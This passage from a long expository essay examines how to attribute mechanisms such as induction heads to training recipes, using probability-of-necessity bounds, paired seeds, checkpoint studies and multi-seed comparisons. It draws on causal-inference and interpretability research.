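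The success rates should come from runs that resemble the run in question. In the unanimous case from earlier, R and R0 yield heads in 95% and 10% of runs at the low learning rate, and in 45% and 30% at the high one. The averages are again 70% and 20%, but the bounds depend heavily on what the lab knows about the network:

| What the lab knows | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The average rates only | 0.71 | 1 |
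| The rates at each learning rate, but not which one this network had | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| This network had the low learning rate | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| This network had the high learning rate | 0.33 | 1 |

The row for an unknown learning rate uses Dawid and colleagues' result that separate rates for each context can narrow the range and never widen it, even if nobody knows which context the case belongs to.

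Knowing how the cause works can also help. In one of their examples, aspirin affects headaches only by changing an intermediate condition in the body, and it changes that condition in at most about a quarter of patients. For everyone else, the aspirin can't have made a difference. With the same recovery rates of 30% and 12%, the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.76, while the lower bound stays at 0.6. If repeated passages promote induction heads only through a simpler head, and that head usually forms whatever the recipe, a similar calculation would limit how often the passages could have been necessary.

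These calculations assume that the recipe was chosen for reasons unrelated to whether M would form. Tian and Pearl show how much this matters with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it. By the formula above, the drug's PN could be as low as 0.125. Outside the trial, people choose whether to take the drug, and half do. The death rate is 2 in 1,000 among those who take it and 28 in 1,000 among those who don't.

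According to the trial, 14 in 1,000 of the whole population would die if nobody took the drug. But the deaths among people who avoid the drug already come to 14 in 1,000 of the whole population, since those people make up half of it. That leaves no deaths among the people who chose the drug if they had gone without it. The drug therefore made the difference in every one of their deaths, and its PN is 1. (The patients who were dying anyway had all avoided it.)

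A lab that assigns recipes without looking at the seeds doesn't have this problem with its own networks. The problem could still arise with a network trained elsewhere, if the people who trained it chose R because of something they had already seen in their runs.

### Running every seed under both recipes

In medicine, nobody can observe how the same patient would do both with and without a treatment, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of statistical causality. A lab can come much closer to observing both outcomes for a network by training each seed under both recipes, provided the seed fixes the same random choices each time.

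Here are two invented sets of results for 100 seeds:

| Seeds that form a head under ... | R never prevents a head | R sometimes prevents a head |
|---|---|---|
| Both recipes | 20 | 10 |
| Only R | 50 | 60 |
| Only R0 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither recipe | 30 | 20 |
| Success rates (R, R0) | 70%, 20% | 70%, 20% |
| PN | 50/70 = 0.71 | 60/70 = 0.86 |

A lab that ran R and R0 on separate sets of seeds would expect the same two success rates in both cases, so it couldn't tell the cases apart. The pairs show that R was necessary for 50 of its 70 heads in one case and 60 in the other.

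R is necessary more often in the case where it also prevents some heads. The gain is 50 points in both cases, so each head that R prevents has to be offset by an extra head that only R produces.

Once the lab has the pairs, it doesn't need a probability for any of these 70 networks, because it can look up the seed and see whether a head formed under R0. A PN of 0.71 describes only the group. Delbianco and colleagues write that a population can serve as "epistemic scaffolding" for a claim about an individual without being part of the causal fact. PN remains useful for a network that the lab can't rerun because nobody recorded its seed or another run would cost too much.

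### Can we assume that R never prevents a head?

*Monotonicity* is the assumption that no seed forms a head under R0 but fails to form one under R. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention". If it holds, the share x − 0.50 in the lab's table is zero, and PN is exactly equal to its lower bound:

$$PN = \frac{P(M \mid R) - P(M \mid R_0)}{P(M \mid R)}$$

For the lab this gives 0.71 without any pairs. However, *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) notes that the monotonicity assumption can fail even in a randomised experiment, for example when a treatment helps most people but works less well than the alternative in some subgroups.

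Monotonicity is doubtful in training because changing the data changes the updates, and each update starts from the weights the last one left. A seed that only just forms a head under R0 could easily fail to form one under R, even if the repeated passages help with most seeds.

Success rates can refute monotonicity but can't establish it. At the high learning rate in the mixed case, R yields a head less often than R0 (30% against 40%), so R must prevent a head in at least 10% of seeds. If R yields a head more often than R0, the rates are compatible with monotonicity but also with R preventing a head in many seeds, even if R is a positive cause in Eells' sense.

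Dawid and colleagues don't rely on monotonicity because nobody could ever check it in people. Paired seeds make it possible to check in networks, although a zero in the "only R0" row doesn't prove it. If R prevented a head from forming in 3% of all seeds, a sample of 100 would still contain no such seed about one time in 20.

The yes-or-no test for M also misses some of what R does. For example, the result might not change if the recipe turns a complete head into a partial one. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) derives bounds for outcomes with several ordered levels, such as no head, a partial head and a complete head. Assuming monotonicity narrows some of these bounds too.

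### The doubled-risk rule in court

Civil courts have to make the same inference when someone sues over a disease that a product sometimes causes but that people also get without it. The claimant must show that the product can cause the disease and also that it caused the disease in this person, which is called *specific causation*. The usual standard for specific causation is that it must be more probable than not.

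Courts have often accepted proof that the product more than doubles the risk. The *relative risk* is the probability of the outcome with exposure divided by the probability without it, and the lower bound on PN is 1 − 1/(relative risk). So PN exceeds 0.5 if the relative risk is above 2 and people's exposure had nothing to do with their prospects. In the lab's experiment, the relative risk for R is 3.5, well above 2.

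The rule doesn't work in reverse, because PN can be above 0.5 even when the relative risk is below 2. Success rates of 30% and 20% give a relative risk of 1.5, and PN could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. Rates of 90% and 60% give the same relative risk, but PN can't exceed 0.44. A court that rejected every claim with a relative risk below 2 would be treating the lower bound on PN as PN itself.

An estimate above 2 may also be due to chance. *Causality and Association* (2007), which compares legal and statistical approaches to causation, mentions a stricter proposal that requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 2. With 100 seeds per recipe, the interval for the lab's relative risk starts at about 2.3, so R would pass. With the same success rates but only 20 seeds per recipe, the interval would start at about 1.4, and R would fail.

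The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a more basic objection. Exposure can bring the disease forward in people who would have developed it later anyway. Comparing how many people eventually get the disease does not attribute these cases to the exposure, though these people may have lost years of health because of it. The relative risk is then biased in favour of the defendant.

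The same thing can happen with induction heads. Take the paired results in which R never prevents a head, and suppose that 15 of the 20 seeds that form a head under both recipes form it thousands of steps earlier under R. R was necessary for 50 of the 70 heads to exist at the end of training, but it was necessary for 65 of the 70, or 93%, to form as early as they did. If every seed eventually formed a head under both recipes, the relative risk at the end of training would be 1 and PN would be 0, even if R had made every head form earlier by half the length of training.

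The lab can deal with this by stating the effect more exactly, for instance as "a head by step 4,000", and checking both runs at that step. This is harder for courts, because they seldom know when a claimant would have fallen ill without the exposure.

### When the cause wasn't necessary

Even with a precise effect and a full set of paired seeds, PN is not a reliable guide to causes that preempt others. In the earlier example, the repeated code produced a head that the web pages would otherwise have produced. If this happened in all 100 networks in an experiment, the code would have a PN of 0 compared with training on the web pages alone, even though it produced every head.

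Urbaniak and colleagues describe a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects all other applicants without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan, and the bank rejects her. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her for bad credit. If she had had good credit, the bank would still have rejected her without checking. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, yet the bank clearly rejected her because of her gender. The probability of necessity (PN) can't distinguish the two, because it doesn't hold fixed the fact that the bank never checked her score.

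Tian and Pearl acknowledge that PN is too crude for processes with several stages, where a definition of causation has to include the steps between cause and effect. Success rates can't show those steps because they are based only on whether each finished network has a head.

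## What can be learned from watching a single run?

Researchers can look for the steps that success rates leave out by taking apart the finished network or by examining checkpoints saved during training. Either way, the causal claim they can make depends on what they changed and what they measured.

### Taking apart a finished network

Suppose a researcher in the fictional lab has only one network, trained with R. She finds a second-layer head that passes the test for an induction head. When she *ablates* the head (replaces its output with zeros or an average), the network becomes much worse at continuing repeated text.

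She observed the head's attention and output and intervened on the head. Her experiment supports the claim that this head helps this network to copy, a claim about M's effect on behaviour.

Even this claim is easy to overstate. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. After a head is ablated, later parts of the network can partly compensate for it, so the drop in performance also reflects their response. They compare this with experiments on zebra finches, where temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts singing, but permanently destroying it causes only a passing deficit. To establish what a head does, researchers should state the operation they think it performs and predict which other quantities an ablation will and won't change.

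However carefully she does this, she won't learn why training produced the head. She changes M in a network that R has already produced, so the recipe and the seed are the same with and without the ablation. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about the difference M(R, s) − M(R0, s).

The head's usefulness is not enough to fill this gap. The ablation shows only that the head lowers the loss (the network's prediction error) at the end of training. To conclude that training built the head because it lowers the loss, we would also need to know that it lowered the loss while it was forming. Even a head that was useful throughout could have formed because of repeated passages, recurring names or quotations, since copying helps with all of them.

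### What one network proves

One network with an induction head proves that R can produce M or, in the notation for seeds, that P(M | R) is greater than zero. This refutes the claim that recipes like R never produce induction heads. Similarly, one network without a head refutes the claim that R always produces them.

A single run is very weak evidence about how often R yields M. If the true rate were only 5%, a lab would still get a head on its first attempt one time in 20. If the researcher picked this network because it had a head, the rate could be far lower. She also has no network trained with R0, so she has no evidence that R makes a head more likely.

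Showing that a recipe *can't* yield M takes a different kind of argument, because the next seed might succeed however many have failed. Such an argument exists for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues describe a circuit of two heads in different layers. The first copies information about the previous token into each position, and the second, the induction head itself, uses that information. A one-layer transformer can't contain this circuit, and earlier work by the same group found induction heads in two-layer networks but not in one-layer ones.

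Comparisons between recipes establish a different existence claim. In *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright points out that a positive result in an ideal randomised trial shows that the treatment worked in at least some participants, but not which ones. She calls this *anonymous* evidence. The lab's success rates are also anonymous, since they show that R made the difference for at least 50 of the 70 heads, but not which ones. The researcher with a single network, by contrast, can point to a head but can't say what caused it.

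### Induction heads during training

Checkpoints also show when changes happened during training. Olsson and colleagues saved dozens of checkpoints for each of several architectures and measured in-context learning as the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. In their language models with more than one layer, whatever the size, most of this ability appeared during a short phase early in training. Induction heads formed during the same phase, which was visible as a bump in the loss curve.

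This timing is evidence that the heads improve in-context learning, so it concerns M's effect on behaviour. It is weaker evidence than an ablation because something else that changed in the same phase could have caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their evidence about large models.

The same record can also rule out some causes of M. In the earlier example, a lab trains on repeated code first and on repeated web pages second. If the halfway checkpoint already contains a complete head, and the head survives to the end, the web pages didn't produce it. Nobody could learn this from the finished network alone. The checkpoint doesn't show that the code produced the head, though, because everything else in the first half of training also came before the checkpoint.

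Later studies confirmed the timing but complicated other parts of the account. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers learned a task that required finding the correct label earlier in the text, and their loss fell suddenly as induction circuits formed. In the trained network, cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. At earlier checkpoints, however, those heads had helped reduce the loss, which an ablation done only at the end of training would have missed.

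Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. Its induction circuit formed over two stages of training, the second ending at step 17,500 of 50,000. They estimated how small changes to each head's weights would affect the network's predictions. The results for three other seeds looked broadly similar. Since they didn't vary the recipe, their study shows how the circuit developed but not which part of the recipe was responsible.

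The contribution of induction heads can also change after they form. Biderman and colleagues cite findings that in-context learning may be limited to an early stage of training and that language models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it in their weights.

### A temporary dip below chance

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied a mistake that language models make briefly early in training. The models had to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears once.

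They used published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. All three started near chance when choosing between the two names, then fell below it, and later got nearly every sentence right. The smallest model was right only 32% of the time at step 2,000, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily.

Dahiya and Blondin measured the preference as the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. In the smallest model, the average was −0.753 at the lowest point and +3.790 at the end of training. They carried out two main interventions:

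- **Replacing the output of heads.** At the lowest point of each model, they identified a set of heads that favoured the repeated name. On a separate set of prompts, they replaced each head's output with its average output on sentences without a repeated name. The preference for the correct name rose by 0.804, 0.285 and 0.381 in the three models, from smallest to largest. Another test, which changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, showed that they copy the name.
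- **Transplanting later parameters.** In each finished model, they found the head that did most to support the correct answer, which it does by lowering the score of the repeated name. In the smallest model, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of that name at the lowest point, but 85% a thousand steps later. They put the head's final parameters into the early checkpoint and left everything else unchanged. This raised the preference from −0.753 to +0.849, or 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, it closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

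Both interventions test how components affect behaviour. The transplant uses parameters from later in training to give the early model a head it had not yet developed. The result shows that this head could already have corrected many of the early mistakes, but it doesn't show what made the head develop.

Dahiya and Blondin say they haven't explained why copying develops first. The training data might favour that order, or lowering the score of a repeated name might be useful only once other heads have raised it. They point out that deciding between these explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training. They also found the dip in nine more runs, which is evidence about how regularly training produces it.

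Disrupting the smallest model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name raised the preference for the correct name by about 0.95 at the lowest point but reduced it by about 4.1 at the end of training. Someone who studied only the final checkpoint might wrongly assume that this state had always helped.

### Leftovers from early training

Researchers once misread finished networks in a similar way. A *class-selective neuron* in an image classifier responds mainly to one class of image, such as dogs. Biderman and colleagues describe these neurons as a promising early route to understanding networks, because each seemed to represent a single recognisable thing. But researchers later found they could ablate these neurons, or train networks to have fewer of them, with little loss of accuracy and sometimes a gain.

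To find out why networks have such neurons at all, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ten copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50. They measured each neuron's selectivity after every epoch (one pass through the training data) using the index

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

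Here μ_max is the neuron's average response to the class it responds to most strongly, and μ_−max is its average response to all the other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

In the early and intermediate layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few. In most of these layers, ablating the most selective neurons did more damage early in training than later. Ablating random neurons did even more damage at every stage, so the selective neurons were never the most important ones in these layers.

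Ranadive and colleagues then added a term to the objective that penalized selectivity. A strong penalty from the start made the networks substantially less accurate, but the same penalty had little effect if it began after the first epoch. They concluded that the selective neurons in a finished network are left over from a period when selectivity was useful.

The ablations concern what selective neurons do at each stage. The penalty changes the recipe, but the outcome measured was the network's accuracy, so this experiment shows that suppressing selectivity early on impairs later learning, but not what made the neurons selective. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that all the layers learn similar, crude features at first because the network is still nearly linear.

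Their account has gaps. A strong penalty at the very start could disrupt training in ways other than reducing selectivity. Their curves are averages over groups of layers, so they don't establish that the neurons that are selective at the end were also selective at the beginning. But the training history corrects two conclusions one might naturally draw from the finished network: that it must rely on its selective neurons, and that neurons it doesn't need now were never useful.

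### Tracing a chain of steps

So far, checkpoints have mostly shown what mechanisms do and when they form. The best case for using them to support a singular claim about the recipe draws on Cartwright's *Single Case Causes* (2015). Sceptics in medicine and public policy argue that nobody can know whether a treatment worked for a particular person, because nobody can observe what would have happened to them without it. Cartwright replies that we often have good evidence about the causal process itself.

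In her example, somebody swallows poison, takes an emetic, vomits violently and recovers. She lists five kinds of evidence that the emetic saved them, and each has a counterpart in the fictional lab:

| Kind of evidence | The poisoning | The training run |
|---|---|---|
| Character of the effect | The timing and extent of the recovery were as expected. | The head forms about as soon after the passages arrive as one would expect. |
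| Side effects of the process | The vomit contained much of the poison. | Predictions improve on second copies of passages before they improve on recurring names. |
| Supporting conditions | The body had not yet absorbed much poison. | The network has two layers, and its texts are long enough to contain both copies. |
| Intermediate steps | The person vomited. | A first-layer head that copies information about the previous token forms first. |
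| No alternatives | The person took no antidote, and few people survive this poison untreated. | The other training text contains almost no repetition. |

Cartwright adds a sixth kind, evidence that each step *produced* the next and didn't just come before it. For example, Dahiya and Blondin observed copying and then suppression, but don't claim to know whether the copying led to the suppression.

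Training is a good place to look for this sixth kind of evidence, because a lab can record every update. With plain gradient descent, an update is a sum of contributions from individual tokens. Let A be the tokens in the second copies of passages and B all the others. The change in the weights at step t is then

$$\Delta w_t = -\eta\Big(\sum_{i \in A} g_i(w_t) + \sum_{i \in B} g_i(w_t)\Big)$$

where η is the learning rate and g_i(w_t) is the gradient of the loss on token i, the direction in which changing the current weights would increase that loss fastest. The lab can therefore work out how much the passages contributed to each change in a head's weights. (Many optimisers rescale each update using earlier gradients, so for them the split is only approximate.)

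Suppose, to use invented figures, the lab finds that the passages contributed 90% of the change that created the first-layer head by step 2,000, and 85% of the change that turned a second-layer head into an induction head by step 3,500. That would be strong evidence that the passages produced this induction head, and it wouldn't depend on any success rates.

They do depend on general knowledge, because the lab has to know that induction heads rely on a simpler head in an earlier layer, and it probably learned that from other networks. Cartwright accepts this. She says her approach doesn't help when we have no plausible idea of how the cause would produce its effect.

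### Does a chain rule out a backup cause?

Cartwright doesn't think intermediate steps are enough by themselves to show that a particular cause produced the outcome. Another cause might have produced the steps, or something else might have intervened between the last step and the outcome. The record of updates helps check for both possibilities, since it shows what was changing the weights at each step.

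But watching a single run can't rule out a backup that would have produced the head if the passages had been absent. Suppose the recurring names in the ordinary text would have produced a head on their own by step 9,000. With the passages, the head forms at step 3,500, and the network then predicts recurring names well. The names contribute little to later updates, partly because the passages have already produced a head. A seed with this backup and a seed without it could therefore leave very similar records.

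The chain therefore supports the claim that the passages produced this head, but not the claim that the head would have been absent without them. To test the second claim, the lab would have to train the same seed without the passages.

Cartwright does not consider this a defect. On her definition, c caused e in an individual if both occurred and c, together with other conditions that actually held, was sufficient for e under the causal principles that apply to that individual. The effect need not depend on the cause, so an idle backup doesn't change whether c caused e. Someone who wants to know whether leaving out the passages would have prevented the head from forming still needs to know whether the backup would have produced it.

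Cartwright counts eliminating the alternatives as conclusive evidence when it can be done. The fictional lab can't easily do it, because some seeds form a head on ordinary text alone and this network's seed may be one of them.

### Is one network the right thing to study?

Two position papers from 2026 criticise how much researchers infer from single networks. Biderman and colleagues object that most studies of circuits examine one network, often at one checkpoint, so nobody knows whether the circuit would exist with another seed or in a larger model. They cite evidence that a network's overall mechanism can stay the same through training while the neurons that carry it out change, so a statement about a particular neuron may describe a detail of one network rather than a stable phenomenon. Hu and colleagues recommend checking which parts of an explanation stay the same across seeds.

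One network may be what we need to understand. If a company releases a single model to millions of people, that model's behavior affects them regardless of what another seed would have produced. Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining a particular model's outputs is useful for purposes such as product assurance and compliance, although they consider it scientifically limited. Cartwright defends case studies on similar grounds, arguing that they can test a causal claim about the case they examine as well as suggest ideas for larger studies.

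This reply seems right about what a mechanism does in a deployed model. An engineer who wants to disable the mechanism needs to know which heads or neurons implement it in that model, even if their positions would differ in another model.

The reply also makes it reasonable to ask how the mechanism formed in that one model, but researchers can't answer that from the finished weights alone. They also need checkpoints and a record of the data order, which a company may not have kept or may not share. To keep the mechanism out of its next model, the company has to know what a changed recipe tends to produce, and one run can't establish that.

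## What do comparisons across many seeds show?

The direct way to find out what a training recipe tends to produce is to run it many times with different seeds. What a lab learns depends on whether it repeats one recipe or several.

Training many seeds of one recipe gives a *rate*, an estimate of P(M | R). For example, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 small networks to switch their activity between four rhythms on command. In all 20, the neurons behind the slowest rhythm formed a group of their own. But how the networks shared neurons among the three faster rhythms varied from run to run, as did the mechanism for switching between a given pair of rhythms. These results describe what the recipe produces, but they don't show which part of it was responsible, because all 20 networks were trained with the same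 recipe.

Comparing many seeds of two or more recipes shows an *effect*, which is the difference between P(M | R) and P(M | R0). The difference is causal if the two sets of runs are alike in everything else that matters.

### Randomising and matching seeds

Seeds are arbitrary numbers, so a lab that fixes its list of seeds in advance has effectively randomised them. Lucky initial weights are then equally likely under both recipes. The lab can still spoil the comparison, for example by replacing failed runs under only one recipe, or by tuning the learning rate for R and reusing it for R0.

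*Matching* means using the same list of seeds to train networks under both recipes. It doesn't change the expected difference between the rates, but it can change the precision of the estimate. With 100 separate seeds for each recipe, the standard error of the fictional lab's 50-point difference is 6.1 points. With the same 100 seeds for both, it is 5.0 points if R never prevents a head, because every seed that succeeds under R0 also succeeds under R, and some of the variation between seeds cancels in the difference. It rises to 6.7 points in the earlier case where R sometimes prevents a head, because there a seed that succeeds under R0 is less likely than average to succeed under R.

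Matching seeds also achieves little if R and R0 differ in width. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the initial weights a seed gives to a small model have no meaningful relation to those it gives to a larger one.

### Which sentences produce a grammatical rule?

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used the same 50 seeds throughout a study of how training data affects grammar. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. A network should turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" This requires the *hierarchical rule*, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. A simpler *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

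Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The test sentences separated them, so a network that followed the hierarchical rule scored 100% and one that followed the linear rule scored 0%. Qin and colleagues compared three recipes:

- questions only
- questions, plus statements to copy in which any extra clause comes at the end ("the dogs that do wait")
- questions, plus statements to copy in which a clause interrupts the main one, as in the unicorn sentence (*centre embedding*)

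All the networks learned the training task perfectly. None of the 50 seeds led to the hierarchical rule when the training data lacked centre-embedded sentences, but most did when it included them. The second recipe is the more useful contrast because it also includes statements to copy, which rules out the copying task itself as the explanation.

A further experiment used five different mixtures of the two kinds of statement. Some runs settled on one rule and scored either 0% or 100%. Others kept swinging between high and low scores until training ended, although their scores on familiar sentences stayed steady. For those runs, whether the network "has" the hierarchical rule depends partly on when training stops.

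The variety of the sentences mattered too. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct grammatical structures among the centre-embedded statements. With fewer than 5, training was stable but the networks memorised the structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. So adding variety makes training less stable when there is very little to begin with, but more stable when there is already a moderate amount.

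These are effects on behaviour. Two networks may follow the same rule through different internal mechanisms, so we can't infer how often training produces a particular circuit from how often it produces the rule.

### When the average describes no network

A mean score across seeds can hide a split between runs that score 100% and runs that score 0%. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on the same question task with 80 seeds per setting. In one comparison, centre-embedded sentences made up 90% of the statements. The three-layer networks clustered around 70%, while most of the six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. If exactly 70% of the six-layer runs had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their mean would also have been 70%, even though no six-layer network scored close to 70%.

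If a share q of the runs succeed, with an average score of μ₁, and the others average μ₀, then

$$\text{mean} = q\,\mu_1 + (1-q)\,\mu_0$$

A change of recipe can raise the mean score across seeds by making success more common or by making the successful networks better. The success rate and the quality of the successful networks can also move in opposite directions. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size over which the mean score fell as the networks grew, although the successful networks kept improving.

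The main experiment used 200 seeds for each size of network. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. One-layer networks never succeeded. At three layers, the scores split abruptly into a high group and a low group. From there, the share of runs scoring above 20% grew gradually with size, while the most common score jumped at a larger size. Someone who trained one network per size could easily see a sudden leap, but with another seed they might see it at a different size or see steady improvement instead.

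Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they used a graded measure, the network's largest error on any one token of the answer. They added this measure because the original scoring counts an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure, which could itself create the two peaks.

They found the same pattern in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each data mixture, they reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most models scored near zero because they didn't produce valid answers. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models reached roughly that level or better. For the 10% mixture, they applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs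 from the closest single-peaked distribution. The test rejected a single peak in the models' graded error (p < 0.001), but their ordinary training loss had only one peak.

The 80 models differed only in the layers that Zhao and colleagues reset and in whatever else the seed controlled during continued training. The rates therefore apply to restarts of one pretrained model, and 80 models pretrained from scratch might vary more.

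Two well-separated peaks make it reasonable to treat M as something a network either has or lacks. A lab should then report the share of runs that produce M and, separately, how strong M is in those networks.

### How many seeds are enough?

Few labs can afford 200 seeds, and many published comparisons use three. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n runs end with M is pⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower limit for the rate:

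$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all with M | Lower limit for the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 |

So a mechanism that appears in three runs out of three might still be absent from most runs of the recipe. It takes 59 successes in a row to raise the lower limit to 0.95. By the same reasoning, the 50 runs without the hierarchical rule put an upper limit of 5.8% on how often that recipe would produce it.

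Comparing two recipes is harder. Suppose M forms in 3 of 3 runs under R and 0 of 3 under R0, the largest possible difference. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs have M, and in two of them all three come from the same recipe. Fisher's exact test therefore gives a two-sided p of 2/20, or 0.10. With three seeds per recipe, no yes-or-no result can reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

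Four seeds per recipe can give a p below 0.05 (p = 0.03), but only if the mechanism appears in every run of one recipe and no run of the other. Real effects are seldom that consistent. With the fictional lab's rates of 70% and 20%, five seeds per recipe would give a p below 0.05 only about one time in four. The lab would need nearly 20 seeds per recipe to get that result four times in five.

Researchers can learn more from a few runs by using graded measurements, as long as the runs vary little. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT with three seeds per setting to study *syntactic attention structure*, in which some attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. The structure normally appears abruptly, near the start of a steep fall in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Chen and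 colleagues could suppress or promote it by adding a term to the objective that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words, and they could lift the suppression at a chosen step.

The timing, which is part of the recipe, had a large effect on M itself. After a brief suppression, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly than usual once the penalty was removed. A longer suppression delayed and weakened it, and when the suppression lasted long enough, the sudden rise no longer happened.

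Their results on grammar depend more on the number of seeds. After 100,000 steps, the ordinary networks chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 74% of the time (standard error 2 points), and the networks with the structure suppressed throughout chose it 67% of the time (standard error 3 points). Chen and colleagues report the difference as significant on a one-sided test, but by these rounded figures it is only about two standard errors, with three runs of each kind.

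They also report that suppressing the structure for just the first 3,000 steps lowered the final loss from 1.77 to 1.75. They picked this setting because it had the lowest loss of those they tried, so the gain is probably overstated. In longer training runs, the advantage was no longer significant.

### When the test for M makes mistakes

More seeds don't help if the test for M is unreliable. Suppose the test detects a share a of the networks that have M, and wrongly reports M in a share b of those that don't. If the true rate is p, the lab will observe

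$$p_{\text{obs}} = b + (a-b)\,p$$

If a test detects a mechanism in 90% of the networks that have it (a = 0.9) and in 10% of those that don't (b = 0.1), true rates of 70% and 20% would appear as 66% and 26%, and a 50-point effect would look like a 40-point one. When a mechanism is rare, most detections may be false, so the measured rate can be far too high.

An effect still shrinks in this predictable way if the errors are equally common under both recipes. If they aren't, the test can show an effect where none exists. Suppose M forms in half of runs under either recipe, but the test misses 10% of the heads under R and 30% of those under R0. The lab will observe rates of 45% and 35%. This could easily happen with induction heads, because more repetition in the data can make the heads stronger, and a test with a fixed threshold detects strong heads more often.

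Sometimes the tool for detecting M has its own seed. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to find meaningful features inside a model, can find different features when they start from different random weights. So when a feature seems present in one model and absent from another, the cause may be a difference between the autoencoders.

A test can also detect something that merely accompanies M. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They used 18 combinations of depth, number of heads and weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights during training), and trained each combination with every pairing of five sets of initial weights and three data orders.

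A network could fit the training strings by checking either that each had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested, which also requires that no bracket closes before it opens. On strings such as "))((", where these rules disagree, most networks came close to following one rule or the other. Some one-layer networks instead classified strings by whether the first symbol was an opening bracket.

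Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track where a string breaks the nesting rule. Networks with such heads on the training strings were more likely to follow the rule on the new ones, and this held separately for two-layer and three-layer networks. The researchers then forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly. This made networks with one type of tracking head worse at applying the rule, but made networks with the other, much more common type better at it. The more common heads were therefore interfering with the rule, even though networks that had them were more likely to follow it.

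A lab could therefore predict quite well which of these networks follow the nesting rule by counting their tracking heads. But the lab would be wrong to say that the heads implement the rule, and its predictions could fail if a new recipe produced networks that follow the rule without tracking heads.

Chen and colleagues found the reverse. Across seeds, networks with more syntactic attention structure weren't better at language tasks, yet using a penalty to suppress the structure during training made networks worse at grammar. Perhaps seeds of a single recipe vary too little in this structure for a correlation to show. The penalty might also have harmed grammar in some other way, since it discouraged all attention between related words, whether or not specialised heads would have formed. Comparing finished networks could not have replaced an experiment in either study.

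### Twenty-five settings, three seeds each

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, studied how the statistics of training documents affect which cue a network relies on when a document contradicts itself. In effect, each of their artificial documents contains several statements that a lamp is red, then one that it is blue, and later a question about its colour. The right answer is the latest value, blue.

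Blue is also the value that appears least often. In every training document, the most recent value is also the rarest, so a network can score perfectly by choosing either one. Liao and Liang varied the number of times the old value appears (3, 5, 8, 12 or 16) and the typical distance between the update and the question (five levels). They trained three networks with 26 million parameters for each of the 25 settings, and all 75 networks answered at least 99.9% of questions correctly.

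They separated the rules by editing new documents, keeping the first "red" and changing the others to "blue". The latest value is still blue, but red is now the rare one. A shift in a network's preference towards red means the network favours rare values, and a shift towards blue means it favours frequent ones. A network that used recency alone would hardly react. The *sign fraction* is the share of 400 documents in which the preference shifts towards red.

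In 13 of the 25 settings, the three seeds differed by more than 0.3 in sign fraction. In eight, they fell on different sides of one half. The most extreme setting had sign fractions of 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. With 400 documents, the standard error for any one network is at most 0.025, so the first and third results are each highly significant, in opposite directions. Testing more documents couldn't have revealed the variation between seeds, because it only makes the measurement of one network more precise. Random hardware error didn't cause the variation, since a rerun with the same seed reproduced the recorded training loss exactly.

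Liao and Liang therefore decline to assign a mechanism to any setting. Even agreement among all three seeds wouldn't have justified assigning one. If each network were equally likely to fall on either side of one half, all three would agree a quarter of the time, so about six of the 25 settings would be unanimous by chance.

A trend across the settings survives nonetheless. Here are the averages over all distances and seeds:

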